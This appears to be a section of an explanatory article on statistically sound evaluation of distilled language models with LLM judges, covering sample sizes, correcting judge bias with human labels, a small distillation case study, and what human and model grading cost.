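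Classifying sentences is simpler than grading long answers, but Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0 votes, for choosing between pairs of answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. Two or three judges from different families are still worth using, because they show how much the result depends on the judge. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, replacing a balanced panel with other combinations changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. But only a comparison with human grades or an answer key can reveal errors that all the judges share.

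### How many prompts a test needs

For a win rate near 50% on $n$ prompts without ties, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The last column gives the true win rate at which a student would have an 80% chance of a result clearly above 50%:

| Prompts | 95% margin | True win rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±11.0 points | 66% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 56% |
| 805 | ±3.5 points | 55% |
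| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 53% |

The 80 questions used for Vicuna could therefore reliably detect only a very large lead. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough for a moderate one.

These margins account only for chance. Suppose a student wins 56% of 500 comparisons. The interval runs from 51.6% to 60.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But if the judge's bias adds 6 points, the student's real win rate is 50%. A bias of that size is realistic: Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own families by 6.7 points on average. By comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points. To rule out both chance and a 6-point bias on 500 prompts, the student would need to win a little over 60%.

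Testers also have to measure the bias rather than assume it favours the student, because a teacher acting as judge may prefer its own text.

### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

To measure it, people grade a random sample of the pairs that the judge graded. The corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta=h_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(g_{\text{all}}-g_{\text{sample}})$$

where $h_{\text{sample}}$ is the student's win rate according to people, $g_{\text{sample}}$ is its win rate on the same pairs according to the judge, and $g_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's figure for the whole test. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how well the judge predicts human verdicts. This is a form of prediction-powered inference.

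In an invented example, the judge prefers the student in 56% of 500 comparisons. People grade 200 of these and prefer the student in 98 (49%), while the judge prefers it in 110 of the same 200 (55%). The judge and the people disagree on 40 pairs, and with that level of disagreement the best weight for the judge's results is about 0.6. The corrected win rate is 49 + 0.6 × (56 − 55) = 49.6%, with a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the result no longer shows the student ahead.

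The margin depends mainly on the number of human verdicts:

| Pairs graded by people | Pairs graded by the judge | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | ±6.9 points |
| 200 | 500 | ±6.1 points |
| 200 | 5,000 | ±5.6 points |
| 400 | 500 | ±4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | ±2.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many judge verdicts narrows the margin of error by half a point, while doubling the number of human verdicts narrows it by 1.4 points, because only the pairs that people grade provide information about the judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a related correction, where the number of human labels limits precision even with unlimited judge verdicts.

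The judge in this example agrees with people 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023, but it saves little human work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and here it is 0.37. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but with this judge that would leave a margin of error of about 20 points.

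Scores need correcting even when the judge and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared estimated win rates for three pairs of models and found that uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

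#### Separate labels for student and teacher

When the judge marks each answer as right or wrong, testers need human labels for both models. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of a model's right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, then a measured score of $p$ implies a true accuracy of

$$\frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 50%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model, 30% of the teacher's wrong answers and 45% of the student's, perhaps because the student's mistakes sound more confident:

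| | Teacher | Student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Judge's score | 66% | 67.5% | +1.5 points |
| Corrected with the teacher's error rates | 60% | 62.5% | +2.5 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

A correction based only on the teacher's answers makes the false lead bigger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Using the same error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate labels for each model and the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by too much, at 14.9 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and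 no correction works well with a judge that poor.

People's verdicts on pairs avoid this problem because each one compares both models. But if the people also reward polished mistakes, the correction will only move the judge's result towards theirs, so experts need to grade the sample.

### A small study that follows much of the design

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, by Vinay Kumar Chaganti, shows what several of these controls can reveal. The teacher, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, generated a summary and five labels for each of 401 news articles. Chaganti trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on these outputs and tested both models on 93 other articles. He also tested the untrained base model on those articles, once on its own, once with a few examples in its prompt and once with its output format fixed.

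Three judges, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, graded the summaries without knowing which model had written them. They compared each summary with the full article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded imitation. Chaganti chose the main comparison after a pilot on 12 articles but before the main grading.

To check the judges, Chaganti also gave them 30 summaries paired with the wrong articles. The judges rated none of these as faithful. This shows that they don't approve everything, but they might still miss a single invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary.

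On an eight-item checklist, the base model passed 56.3% of items, the student 75.1% and the teacher 88.6%. The student therefore closed 58% of the gap between the base model and the teacher.

The student seemed to outperform its teacher on one label, the urgency of the news. It scored 72.4%, compared with 67.7% for the teacher and 55.8% for the base model, so it had apparently closed 139% of the gap between the base model and the teacher.

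But the reference labels were the judges' majority votes, and about 74% of them were "evergreen", meaning not urgent. A program that always answered "evergreen" would have beaten both models. The student gave that answer for most articles, so its win came largely from the uneven labels. Any test with fixed labels should therefore include this baseline.

When the judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, the student seemed to invent much more than it had, because some of its claims came from later in the text. Three training runs with the same data gave accuracies between 11.8% and 58.1% on the label for tone, so a team that trained once could have reported almost any accuracy in that range.

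The study had no human labels. Chaganti calls this its most important gap and proposes collecting about 50 as the next step. Those labels would help calibrate the judges, but if the models were closely matched, the margin of error would be more than 10 points.

### What the full design would cost

Judge verdicts are cheap. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4 that cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Comparing four models (three training runs of a student, plus its base model) with the teacher on 800 prompts, in both answer orders and with three judges, would take 19,200 verdicts and cost about $770 at the 2023 price.

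Experts cost much more. If two experts each spend ten minutes per pair on 500 pairs from one of those runs, they need about 167 hours, or roughly $17,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. With a judge as good as the one in the example above, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The $17,000 is around thirty times what it cost to make Alpaca, which may help explain why small teams rely on a model judge, but it is a minor expense for a company that sells its models.

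Human labels can also be less informative than one would expect from their number. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs, excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality, and found that the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Counting disagreements as ties is better than dropping them, since the pairs that people agree on are probably easier.

Expert grading has to be paid for again with each new model, because grades on one student model's answers are little help in judging another's. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions graded by experts, notes that a new group of experts would give different numbers and that the original group may no longer be available. An answer key can be reused unchanged for each new model.

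Testers can save money by doing the cheap parts first, much as DeShong and colleagues screen judges automatically before asking experts to grade anything. A team could start with the answer-key questions, then use the judges, and pay for experts only if the student is still ahead. The team has to set the stopping rule in advance and publish the result even if the student fails at the first stage.
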